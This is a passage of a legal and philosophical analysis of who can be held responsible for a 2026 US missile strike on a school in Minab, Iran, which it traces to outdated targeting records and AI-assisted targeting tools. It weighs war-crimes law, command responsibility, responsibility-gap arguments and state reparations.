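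A stale record undermines the presumption because an officer who reads "naval base" sees no reason for doubt. Just Security places a working school clearly within the presumption. That is correct about the building, but it helps little if nobody suspects that it is a school. The warnings made a difference here because an officer who knew that the intelligence was about ten years old could no longer treat the entry as settling what stood on the site.

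Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, extends the duty to how staff set up their software. In the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she writes that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that these platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that if the system worked from outdated data, failing to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. So even if Maven failed to flag the school's record, the legal fault could lie with the people who configured it. Bo was writing about targeting platforms in general, and Central Command's configuration of Maven in February is not public.

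Two other rules of targeting offer less protection when a target's record is wrong. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. Just Security treats a strike on an actual school as a violation on its face, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Rona doubts that an honest mistake breaks the rule. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If planners expect no civilians in the building, they will estimate little or no harm, and the rule will not prevent the attack. Verification is therefore the main legal safeguard against an attack like the one at Minab.

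### Why a breach may not be a war crime

Calling such a strike a mistake, as officials often do, does not settle whether anyone broke the law. After an American aircraft fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, a Pentagon investigation attributed the attack to human errors and to process and equipment failures. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* objects that the investigation cited no authority for distinguishing "human errors" from a violation of the law of war.

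A violation also need not be a war crime. Rona cites the Third Geneva Convention, which requires that prisoners of war be allowed musical instruments. Denying them violates the law of war, but no war crimes statute appears to punish it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally but contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions. Rona, who helped draft the document that sets out the elements of the statute's crimes, says the drafters deliberately left this out because they considered the standard too vague to justify punishment.

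The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had no such crime either. In the Kupreškić case, judges of the Yugoslav tribunal (ICTY) held that the duty to take precautions binds everyone as customary law and gives practical content to the rule of distinction. Rona sees this as a possible but unclear link between failed precautions and a crime.

Corn (2024) writes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that war crimes in attacks are almost always defined by conduct. The number of dead at Minab therefore cannot prove a war crime. A prosecutor would have to show what the attackers did and what they had in mind.

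Rona argues that American law is stricter. The federal War Crimes Act also covers violations of some rules in the 1907 Hague Convention. One of these rules requires attackers to do whatever they can to protect places of worship and buildings used for art, science or charity. Rona counts schools among these buildings and concludes that inadequate precautions can be a war crime in an American court. The argument is not secure, because the rule does not mention schools and it also calls for the defending side to mark such buildings and notify the enemy beforehand. Just Security reads the same statute as punishing murder, mutilation and intentional serious injury, with exemptions for collateral damage and lawful attacks.

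### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough. An officer who ordered an attack on what he thought was a naval building did not intentionally direct it against a civilian one. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an outdated database falls well short of the threshold.

Heller (2014), in *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime*, reached a similar conclusion about the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine. He argued that, under the Yugoslav tribunal's case law, the separatists who fired did not commit the war crime of attacking civilians if they honestly believed the plane was a Ukrainian military transport, however negligent that belief was. Heller preferred a murder charge, which is much harder to bring against soldiers of a regular army because the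 law of war permits them to kill in combat.

Others think recklessness is enough. A reckless person consciously takes a serious and unjustifiable risk, whereas a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, collects the main authorities. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its study of customary law that people commit war crimes "wilfully", which it takes to mean either intentionally or recklessly. In the 2003 Galić case, the Yugoslav tribunal's judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Just Security quotes the test that the tribunal's appeal judges set in the Blaškić case, which requires a person who gives an order to have been aware of a "substantial likelihood" that carrying it out would involve a crime.

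The objection is that judges do not make customary law. Cox, a retired military lawyer, surveyed state practice (2019) and found that states do not treat recklessness as sufficient for a war crime. In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021), he noted that the argument that recklessness is enough relies mainly on international tribunals, while states have the primary responsibility for trying these offences. The US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean intentionally. Kumar replies that this narrower reading would not protect anyone from responsibility under international law.

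The authorities on recklessness also do not fit Minab exactly. The jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Kumar quotes, gave the example of someone who shells a town while taking a high risk of killing civilians. That attacker knows civilians live there, whereas at Minab the risk was that the record was wrong. Kumar would ask whether officers had prepared a no-strike list for the town, whether they consulted it, and why they struck on a school day.

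A finding of recklessness may also depend on whether a court considers the risk for one target or for the whole list. Suppose that a list contains 200 stale records, each with an independent 1% chance of hiding a civilian building. An officer who approves one of those targets takes a 1% risk of being wrong. For a commander who approves all 200, the probability that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. It is unclear which probability a court would use, but the difference shows why the case for recklessness may be stronger against the person who approved the list than against the officer who prepared a single target.

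The table applies the rival standards to four hypothetical officers.

| What the officer knew | Breach of the duty to verify? | War crime if knowledge is necessary? | War crime if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record said "naval base" and carried no warning | Probably, if a further check was feasible | No | Unlikely, because the officer was not aware of the risk |
| Many records on the list were years old | Very probably, if a check or delay was feasible | No | Arguable |
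| An analyst had reported that the building was a school | Yes, if the officer did not follow it up | Only if the officer believed the report | A strong case |
| Children were using the building as a school | Yes, and of the rule of distinction | Yes | Yes |

CNN's sources describe something like the second case. Nothing public places anyone who approved the strike in the third or fourth.

The later missiles could change the assessment. One question raised in Just Security is whether anyone saw the result of the first strike before releasing them. If someone did, that person may have known more than the planners. If crews had programmed all the missiles in advance, with no chance to reassess, the question is whether that method satisfied the duty of constant care.

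Kumar reports that in April more than 100 international law experts based in the United States considered a violation of the law of war likely, and a war crime possible if the evidence showed recklessness. Bo was less cautious. She accepts that failed precautions are not a crime in themselves, but treats gross failures to verify as evidence of the attackers' state of mind. She argues that the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that they intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. It is reasonable to infer recklessness in anyone who saw the warnings, but the inference to intent is much weaker because overworked people can overlook obvious things.

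### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran adopted the recklessness standard in its September report. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction. The mission acknowledged that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully published its own investigation.

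The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, and ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It cited civil society organisations that considered failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded from this failure that the United States had acted recklessly and therefore wilfully. Anzalone opens by saying that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which could mislead readers because the mission did not find that the attackers knew the building was a school.

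The finding depends on the disputed claim that recklessness counts as wilfulness. If Cox is right about customary law, the conclusion fails even if the mission has all the facts right. The choice of crime is also questionable. Rona had written in March that lawyers normally reserve the charge of indiscriminate attack for attackers who are indifferent to what the weapon will hit, whereas these missiles apparently hit the building the planners had chosen. The mission can reply that choosing a building without finding out what it is shows the same indifference.

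Rona wrote again after the report appeared, arguing in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The title of the Opinio Juris article is more critical, although its author calls the war an act of aggression and has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during it. The White House and the State Department attacked the Human Rights Council's record and motives. Gulf News reports no response from either to the evidence about verification.

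The mission's finding also gives limited support to the view that commanders are responsible, because it attributed recklessness to the United States, while a criminal court would need to know who was aware of the risk. If the planner never saw the warnings and the officer who bypassed them never saw the file on Minab, it may be hard to prove that either acted recklessly towards the school.

Few courts could try such a person. Rona points out that the International Criminal Court lacks jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Some countries allow their courts to try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, so suspects could face arrest while travelling. A future American administration could also prosecute under the War Crimes Act, which has no time limit for crimes that carry the death penalty. Rona considers either kind of prosecution unlikely. Trumbull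 (2026) argues more broadly in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public a quick legal answer after an attack kills civilians.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility allows a commander to be punished for a subordinate's error only if the error amounts to a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. The prosecutor must also show that the commander knew, or had reason in the circumstances to know, that the forces were committing the crime or about to do so, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or refer it for investigation.

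Just Security describes a more demanding test, under which a commander must know of the violation or consciously disregard information that clearly indicated it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they "should have known", a standard that appears to cover a general whose staff were skipping checks.

Even under the lower standard, a subordinate must have committed a crime, because the commander's offence is failing to prevent or punish it. If the planners honestly believed the building was part of the base, and the crime requires knowledge, they committed no crime and the commander had none to prevent. The program's error cannot serve as the underlying crime, because a program cannot commit one. Command responsibility could apply if a planner recklessly ignored a warning and the court accepted recklessness as sufficient for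 the crime. Some lawyers would widen criminal liability to cover more such cases, which would require changing the law.

A commander who personally orders an attack can be liable for giving the order even without this doctrine. The prosecutor must then prove what the commander knew or intended.

Rona expects the people who set the policies behind the attack to be more exposed to prosecution than those who carried it out. A subordinate following orders would be liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful, which he thinks unlikely here. He suggests that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's criticism of "stupid rules of engagement" could become evidence if a prosecutor showed that it led to changes that caused the strike. Rona also writes that a commander could face prosecution if they should have known that their policies would lead to fatal violations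 of the law of war. However, command responsibility would require those violations to be crimes, and Rona argues that a failure of precaution is not clearly a crime under international law.

### Dereliction of duty

A more practical charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for the US armed forces. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor need not show that anyone meant to hit a school, or settle the dispute over recklessness. An officer who was responsible for checking the age of the intelligence and did not do so could face a court martial even if they sincerely believed the target was a barracks.

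Kumar, citing Cox, reports that American prosecutors ordinarily charge service members under the military code rather than the law of war, and that the code contains no specific war crimes. Cox thinks that murder and involuntary manslaughter fit targeting decisions badly. Dereliction fits better, but it treats the offence as neglect of a task and does not reflect the gravity of killing more than 150 people.

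The duty may be hard to prove. Just Security argues that American doctrine requires current data and forbids officers from simply accepting an inherited database entry. But the 2018 doctrine makes vetting by the intelligence agencies optional, so a commander who skipped that step did not necessarily neglect a duty. The case would be clearer if staff had kept the school on the list after the intelligence on it passed the command's own age limit, or had ignored an order to update that intelligence.

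The prosecutor must also tie the failure to a particular person, and the defence may argue that each officer reasonably expected someone else to check. Kumar notes that the Pentagon has disciplined personnel in only a few past cases. The Minab inquiry is administrative and can recommend further action. According to Just Security, Article 92 covers only uniformed service members, so prosecutors could not use it to charge a civilian analyst who left the record uncorrected, a contractor who configured the software or the defence secretary.

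## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

Criminal law may not reach any of the people involved in the Minab strike. Some philosophers would not consider this a defect in the law. They argue that when machines or large organisations share a task, sometimes no one deserves blame for a resulting harm, and punishing someone anyway would be unjust. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument

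The reasoning combines the work of several philosophers and has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if that person had enough control over its cause and knew the relevant facts.
2. If a system learns from data, the people who build and use it cannot foresee or control everything it does.
3. If many people contribute to a decision, each controls only a small part of it and knows only some of the facts.
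4. Some harms therefore occur although no one had both enough control and enough knowledge.
5. No one deserves blame for those harms.

The claim about learning systems comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally, he writes, a machine's manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that behavior, and the maker is responsible for any defect. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each crossing was and uses those records to choose later routes. If it drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the error came from what the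 rover learned on Mars.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and asks whom to put on trial. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict every choice of a system that learns. The commander accepts some risk by launching it, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander would then answer for choices made by someone or something else. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to bear the blame.

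Matthias thought that society could not give up learning machines and would have to revise its rules about blame and liability. Sparrow, by contrast, argued that someone must be able to answer for each death in a just war, so armed forces should not use weapons that typically make this impossible. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, so a single strike for which no one can answer would not be enough to condemn the technology behind it.

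Sparrow's aircraft is also a poor model for a system that misses information, because he stipulates that it knew exactly what it was doing. His example of a fighter pilot is closer. The pilot's computer interprets radar data and displays each object as an icon marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire but depends on the icons. Sparrow asks whether we can still blame the pilot if an icon is wrong, and leaves the question open.

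Machine learning explains little of what is known about Minab, because the error was in a record that people kept. If there is a responsibility gap in this case, it comes mainly from the number of people involved.

### Many hands and the nearest human

That difficulty is much older than AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thought they distorted the idea of responsibility. He still thought individuals could be blamed, and preferred to judge each official by what that official caused and whether they acted willingly.

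Later work has made the supposed gap look smaller. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such conclusions "too quick". Minab looks more like a case in which different people are responsible for different parts of what happened than one in which nobody is responsible for anything. One official may be to blame for leaving two intelligence tools unconnected, and another for setting aside a warning about old records. Neither caused the whole disaster, but that does not excuse what each of them did.

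In practice, organisations often blame someone whether or not that person deserves it. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish on aviation accidents. Automated systems took over more of the flying, but people still treated the pilot as responsible for the flight, and the nearest human operator took the blame when the technology failed. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

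At Minab, the officer who produced the coordinates is the obvious person to blame, but had little influence over the data or the timetable. Blaming that officer would satisfy the demand for a culprit without fixing the causes of the error. Elish's warning could therefore apply whether no one can fairly be held responsible or the people who deserve blame are further from the strike.

### A fact that no one was shown

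The argument is strongest for misses. A person can examine a false alarm and reject it, but a miss leaves nothing on the screen to examine. Matthias observes that engineers cannot inspect a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, to see what information it lacks. They can only test it and draw conclusions from its answers. He adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. An officer who sees the words "naval base" and no warning seems to lack both the knowledge and the control that blame requires.

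But a person can control how often a system misses things without controlling any particular miss. Matthias's own example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it treat doubtful cells as cancerous, so it rarely overlooks a cancer but raises more false alarms. Suppose an image model overlooks 2% of schools in tests. In a region with 500 schools, it will overlook about ten, though nobody can say in advance which ten. Whoever accepts that rate knowingly takes a risk with other people's lives, so such statistics matter for blame, even though Matthias dismisses them because they guarantee nothing about a single case.

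He excuses the cancer program's designers partly because the program is meant for remote places that have no pathologist to check its results. That reason does not apply to the Minab planners, who had weeks to check the fixed sites.

A more recent version of the argument concerns AI agents, language models that plan their own steps, use other tools and continue until they judge a task complete. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers their use in data fusion. A commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks probably holds a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent would decide which sensors to consult, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when it had enough evidence. It could also use earlier cases to adjust how much confidence it required. Davidovic argues that the agent would then be making the judgments that matter most, even if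 a person approved the attack. She says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in this direction, but in its January 2026 AI strategy the Pentagon promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

To explain why final approval is not enough, Davidovic describes a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. The police told her that someone like him was near the scene and that he owned the right type of gun, but they left out a video that proved his alibi. The omission explains the injustice far better than her signature on the charge does. Her position closely resembles that of a commander who approves a strike based on a file that leaves out the school.

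Davidovic also rejects two other ways of keeping people in control. She thinks the judgments developers make when they build and test an agent are too remote to explain a particular strike. Nor could people monitor the agent as it works without another AI system, because it would process too much data. She concludes that requiring a human signature in such cases is "window-dressing" and distracts from better testing and technical safeguards.

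Her analogy is persuasive about the prosecutor, but it does not establish a responsibility gap. The police officer who withheld the alibi is plainly to blame. If software selects the evidence, the nearest equivalent to the officer is whoever gave it that job knowing no one could check what it left out. Davidovic would say that this decision is too distant to explain why one building was hit and another was not. That may be true, but people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they could not have predicted who would suffer.

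### The claim that someone is always responsible

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, deny that such gaps in responsibility exist. They argue that people make a series of decisions before any autonomous system enters service, so "a chain of responsibility is always present". They would give machines more freedom than many critics want. A commander would set out the purpose and limits of a mission, as Western armies do for junior officers, and the machine would work out how to carry it out.

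The chain of responsibility is real, and investigators can use it to work out who had a duty and whom to question. But it doesn't settle who deserves blame, which is what the responsibility gap argument is about. Each person in the chain may have done their job reasonably well and still passed on an error. A commander who gives only broad instructions will also know less about what the machine leaves out, which makes it harder to blame that commander for a particular miss.

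Schieman replies to Sparrow that an autonomous weapon is morally a tool, which deserves neither praise nor blame, and that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for a wrongful killing. This argument applies even better to decision support software, since a person still orders the attack. But tools sometimes fail without anyone being at fault, as when a well-maintained rifle jams or a carefully tested program overlooks a school.

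The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The second claim has some merit, though it sounds callous when applied to more than 150 deaths. Matthias himself notes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A government can compensate families and correct its databases without first finding a guilty individual.

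### When not knowing is itself a fault

The most promising reply to the gap argument is that ignorance can be culpable. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it results from an earlier failure to check. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies cannot defend herself by saying she did not know the patient was allergic, because she is to blame for not asking. The first step of the gap argument therefore excuses too many people if it covers everyone who lacked the relevant fact, including those who should have had it.

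Similarly, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) point out in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the law requires commanders to seek information reasonably available to them and forbids them from relying unreasonably on what subordinates tell them. They think these rules should also prevent commanders from blindly accepting software's recommendations.

A person is culpable for not knowing something only if they had an earlier duty to check, a practical way to do so and some reason to think that a check might matter. Culpability also depends on whether the check would probably have revealed the missing fact. At Minab it probably would have, because recent images showed a playground and separate entrances. Whether the other conditions were met depends on the person's job.

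The analyst who wrote the 2019 note apparently had the decisive information but may not have known that it would go no further. If training had covered change requests, the analyst should have known that a note was not enough. If colleagues routinely treated a note as sufficient, most of the blame moves to whoever let them believe it was. An analyst who prepared the target in 2026 lacked the information itself. Checking one building against a recent image would have been easy, but perhaps not for someone working through hundreds of records to meet a superior's deadline.

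A database manager has a clearer duty to keep records accurate but less reason to suspect any particular one. Some entries were bound to go out of date, and with few people assigned to Iran's navy, it may have been reasonable to leave the Minab entry for later. Failing to mark it as unreliable, or to tell commands that another tool held relevant notes, would be harder to excuse. The many-hands problem also arises over time, since the error lasted about ten years and several managers probably held the post during that period. Someone who took over a few months before the war may have had little chance to fix it.

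The case for blame is strongest against commanders, if CNN's sources are right that senior officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Those officers would have known that the records needed checking, so their ignorance of the school was at least partly a choice. A commander whose staff removed the warnings from a summary is less to blame, unless that commander had told them to leave such details out.

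A developer's responsibility depends on what the company knew about the software and what it told users. Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to the user once the maker has disclosed a limitation. That is fair if the disclosure is specific. An officer told only that the system may make errors would not learn that it never compares a record with recent images. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. If its developers knew of that expectation and knew it was wrong, they had good reason to correct it. If they did not know how staff were using the system during the war, they may still be at fault for not asking, but the case against them is weaker.

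Culpable ignorance therefore closes much, but not all, of the gap. A sceptic can object that people often fail to check because they do not realise that they should. If that ignorance is blameworthy only when it results from an earlier fault, then blame requires tracing the faults back to someone who knowingly took a risk. The commanders who bypassed the warnings may have done exactly that, but a database manager might never have done so. Most people would reject so strict a test, since they readily blame a driver who never thought to look in the mirror.

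A harder objection to answer is that the fault may be small compared with the harm. Neglecting a record is usually a minor failing, and other officials presumably neglected similar records that contained nothing critical. It would be strange to treat one of them as a killer and the rest as slightly careless when they all did the same thing. Several minor faults by different people do not make any one person to blame for all the deaths. Part of the responsibility gap therefore remains even if everyone involved was somewhat at fault.

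### Whether human warfare has the same gap

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller questions whether AI makes any of this worse. In a 2023 article, which Bo answered in 2025, he argues that a responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that exists when people do the fighting. Soldiers already kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. His examples include a soldier who fires on a vehicle, sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, and a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller expects autonomous weapons to identify targets more accurately than people do, which would leave fewer deaths for which no one is responsible.

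Bo agrees that human warfare has an accountability gap but denies that it is inevitable. The gap exists partly because the law mainly punishes intentional harm and governments are reluctant to pursue other cases. She cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The person estimating casualties feels pressure from the commander, the commander believes the intelligence was good, and software gives both of them something else to blame.

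Bo's other objection is that Heller compares humans with machines, though the two no longer work separately. Programmers, data labellers and analysts shape what a system produces, and its output then shapes what officers decide. An earlier fault in the data may make a human mistake almost unavoidable. Bo also notes that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no reliable standard for judging the machines.

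Without statistics, Heller cannot show that AI will reduce the number of deaths for which no one can fairly be held responsible, nor can his opponents show that it has increased that number. Heller is right that an honest mistake does not become a new moral problem just because a computer contributed to it. The officer who trusted the Minab record is in much the same position as the soldier who sees a tank. But deaths left unexplained by an old practice are a poor reason to accept more, especially when an institution could record what its software displayed and who relied on it.

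Bo expects that as people move from carrying out attacks to supervising systems, criminal courts will look more at failures to supervise and at whether the accused could have foreseen the risk of harm to civilians. This would bring the law closer to the idea of culpable ignorance. She acknowledges that it may be impossible to prove what caused an error if no one can explain how the system reached its result. When she wrote, no one had faced prosecution for a war crime involving an AI targeting system.

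### Adapting criminal law to close the gap

Scharf and Bazzy think judges could close the gap by adapting existing doctrines. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza on their similarity to known militants. According to press reports, about one in ten of those it marked had little or no connection with Hamas, and officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target. Scharf and Bazzy argue that punishing only those officers would do nothing about the commanders who approved such brief reviews.

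One proposal is to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders must train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and punish offenders. For software, training would mean proper design, testing and correction of errors, and punishment would fall on the people responsible for the software. A commander could be liable for a violation they should have known about, and so could developers, procurement officers and operators, who each have some authority over the system.

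One difficulty with the proposal is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intentions. It is also hard to treat developers as commanders, since a programmer may be unable to stop an attack and may not even know that one is under way.

Their second proposal relies on accessory liability, which punishes people who help others commit a crime. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and support, knowing the attackers were likely to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy would treat software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold people liable if they knowingly contributed to a system that made unlawful attacks more likely.

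The comparison is weakest when a system misses information. Katanga helped a group whose members intended to commit crimes. Nothing public suggests that the planners of the Minab strike intended a crime, and a developer cannot be an accessory to a crime that nobody committed. The proposal fits Lavender better because Lavender's errors were false alarms, at a rate that commanders reportedly knew and accepted. The rate of misses may be unknown because no one has counted the facts that the system failed to show.

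Scharf and Bazzy claim that their approach would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. It would do so only if courts punish people who should have known of the danger as well as those who knew. Scharf and Bazzy suggest this standard in places. If courts punish only those who knew, a cautious official has a reason not to ask.

They reject the simpler solution of strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault. Some scholars have tried to base strict liability on a doctrine from the Yugoslav tribunal that makes members of a criminal group liable for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, and that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it. True strict liability would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. Governments are unlikely to agree to either, and some experts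 fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them. A criminal conviction also expresses moral blame, so convicting someone who took all reasonable care would cause the injustice that Matthias and Sparrow set out to avoid.

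## The view that the state and the military institution should answer

Some lawyers want the state and its armed forces to answer for a miss even if nobody can identify a guilty official. They argue that a miss usually results from decisions about money, staff and speed that only the institution controls.

### Why a miss often begins with the institution

Analysts can ask for a record to be corrected, but they do not set staffing levels. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA target analyst who said in a Sky documentary that analysts routinely warned senior personnel that facility records had gone years without review, although internal rules required revalidation every three to five years. He also alleged that the military had fully developed only a small fraction of its hundreds of thousands of potential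 targets in Iran, and that leaders considered this level of upkeep acceptable.

This is one former employee's account, though it fits the GAO's finding that staff updated the database largely by hand. One outdated entry may be one person's oversight, but leaders who knowingly leave many entries unchecked have accepted that some will be wrong. But more frequent checks might not have been enough at Minab, because reviewers looked at the site several times and still missed the school.

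Leaders also set the pace of attacks. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's language model, Grok. Natali Gbele, in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), puts the number of targets struck in the first four days at nearly 2,000. Even the lower figure averages about 20 targets an hour.

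Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military building. They treat the software as one part of a larger targeting organisation, where it brings old intelligence into decisions faster and leaves people less time to question that intelligence. They also warn that if this speed becomes normal, lawyers may accept hurried checks as all that was feasible.

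Gbele similarly describes verification as a chain of collection, analysis and classification, not a single decision. She cites a report for the Yugoslav tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign, which said commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and make proper use of the available technical means. In her view, commanders must now also check that their AI systems are reliable.

The institution decided how to maintain the database, which tools to connect to it and how quickly to strike, so the case against it does not depend on whether Maven made matters worse at Minab.

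Rona adds that regulators, courts and customers can all penalise a company whose product injures people, while armed forces face few such pressures. He therefore expects armed forces to favour AI that errs towards marking things as targets. Making the institution answer for its errors would supply some of the missing pressure.

### How this differs from blaming no one

People who believe in a responsibility gap and people who want the institution to answer can agree that no individual deserves much blame for a particular miss. They disagree about what follows from this. The institution may have had enough control and knowledge even if no single person had both.

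At Minab, one part of the government held the analyst's 2019 note, another could obtain recent satellite images, and the country's leaders chose when the war would start. If nobody working on the target had read the note, the government can hardly be said to have "known" about the school. But it could easily have found out, and only the government could have made sure the note reached the people planning the strike. It can therefore owe the victims an explanation and compensation even if every official involved made only a small mistake.

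### How a state becomes responsible

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in articles that lawyers widely regard as customary law. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

The armed forces are an organ of the state, so their acts are easy to attribute to it. The acts of a general, a DIA analyst and a missile crew all count as acts of the United States, even if one of them disobeyed orders. Contractors' acts also count if they worked on the military's instructions or under its direction or control. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) takes the broader view that all the design and programming of an autonomous weapon is attributable to the state that deploys it. That may go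 too far for software a company developed on its own, but the decision to rely on the software is still attributable to the state.

A claimant generally need not prove that anyone intended harm. The International Law Commission explains that intention matters only if the obligation itself requires it. A wrongful act can also consist of several actions and omissions together. A criminal case over Minab might fail because a prosecutor would need to find one person who knew enough to be guilty. A claimant against the state could combine the note that led to no action, the failed reviews and the bypassed warnings, because all of them were the conduct of one state.

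The claimant must still prove a breach. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so a state that did so but hit a school anyway has not broken that rule. The United States could also rely on its own manual's more lenient reading of that duty.

Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can violate the other rules of targeting. Crootof writes in *The Case for War Torts* (2022) that the law excuses mistakes that are both objectively and subjectively reasonable. The dispute may matter little for Minab, because the warnings in the databases make the mistake there hard to call reasonable.

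The rules on attacks apply to armed conflict, so neglecting the database in peacetime was probably not a violation in itself. But the neglect would be evidence of what the planners should have known when they relied on those records for the war. A Lawfare analysis also argues that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could put the United States in breach.

An officer facing a court martial could point out that American doctrine makes vetting optional, but a state cannot use its internal rules to justify breaking international law. The United States also could not excuse the strike by arguing that the war was self-defence, because the law of war binds both sides regardless of which side was right to fight.

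### What the state owes after a breach

A state responsible for wrongful conduct must stop it and, if circumstances require, guarantee that it will not happen again. The Minab strike was over quickly, but other records of the same age remained in the database. A meaningful guarantee would include checking those records before anyone used them to plan another attack.

The state must also make full reparation. Since nothing can restore the dead, this would mean compensation for the families and satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology. Iran's conduct could affect the amount, because the Commission's articles take account of negligence by the injured state. The United States might argue that Iran should not have run a school next to a missile base, though the school's separate walls and entrances would weaken that argument.

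The duty to investigate has a separate basis in the rules on war crimes and other violations. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement issued two weeks after the strike, says that governments must investigate violations by their own forces and prosecute where appropriate, and calls on the United States to publish its findings. The legal commentator Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), goes further, saying that a thorough, independent and publicly disclosed investigation "is the law." The duty to investigate is well established, but the Commission's articles contain no general rule that a state must publish what it finds.

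### War torts and condolence payments

Even when a state pays reparations, they normally go to the victims' state. Crootof notes that governments often sign away their citizens' claims in peace treaties, and that a government that receives money need not pass it on to the victims. If the attack was lawful, no one owes the victims anything under international law. A court may find that a strike on a school the analysis missed was lawful if it accepts that the attackers made a reasonable mistake.

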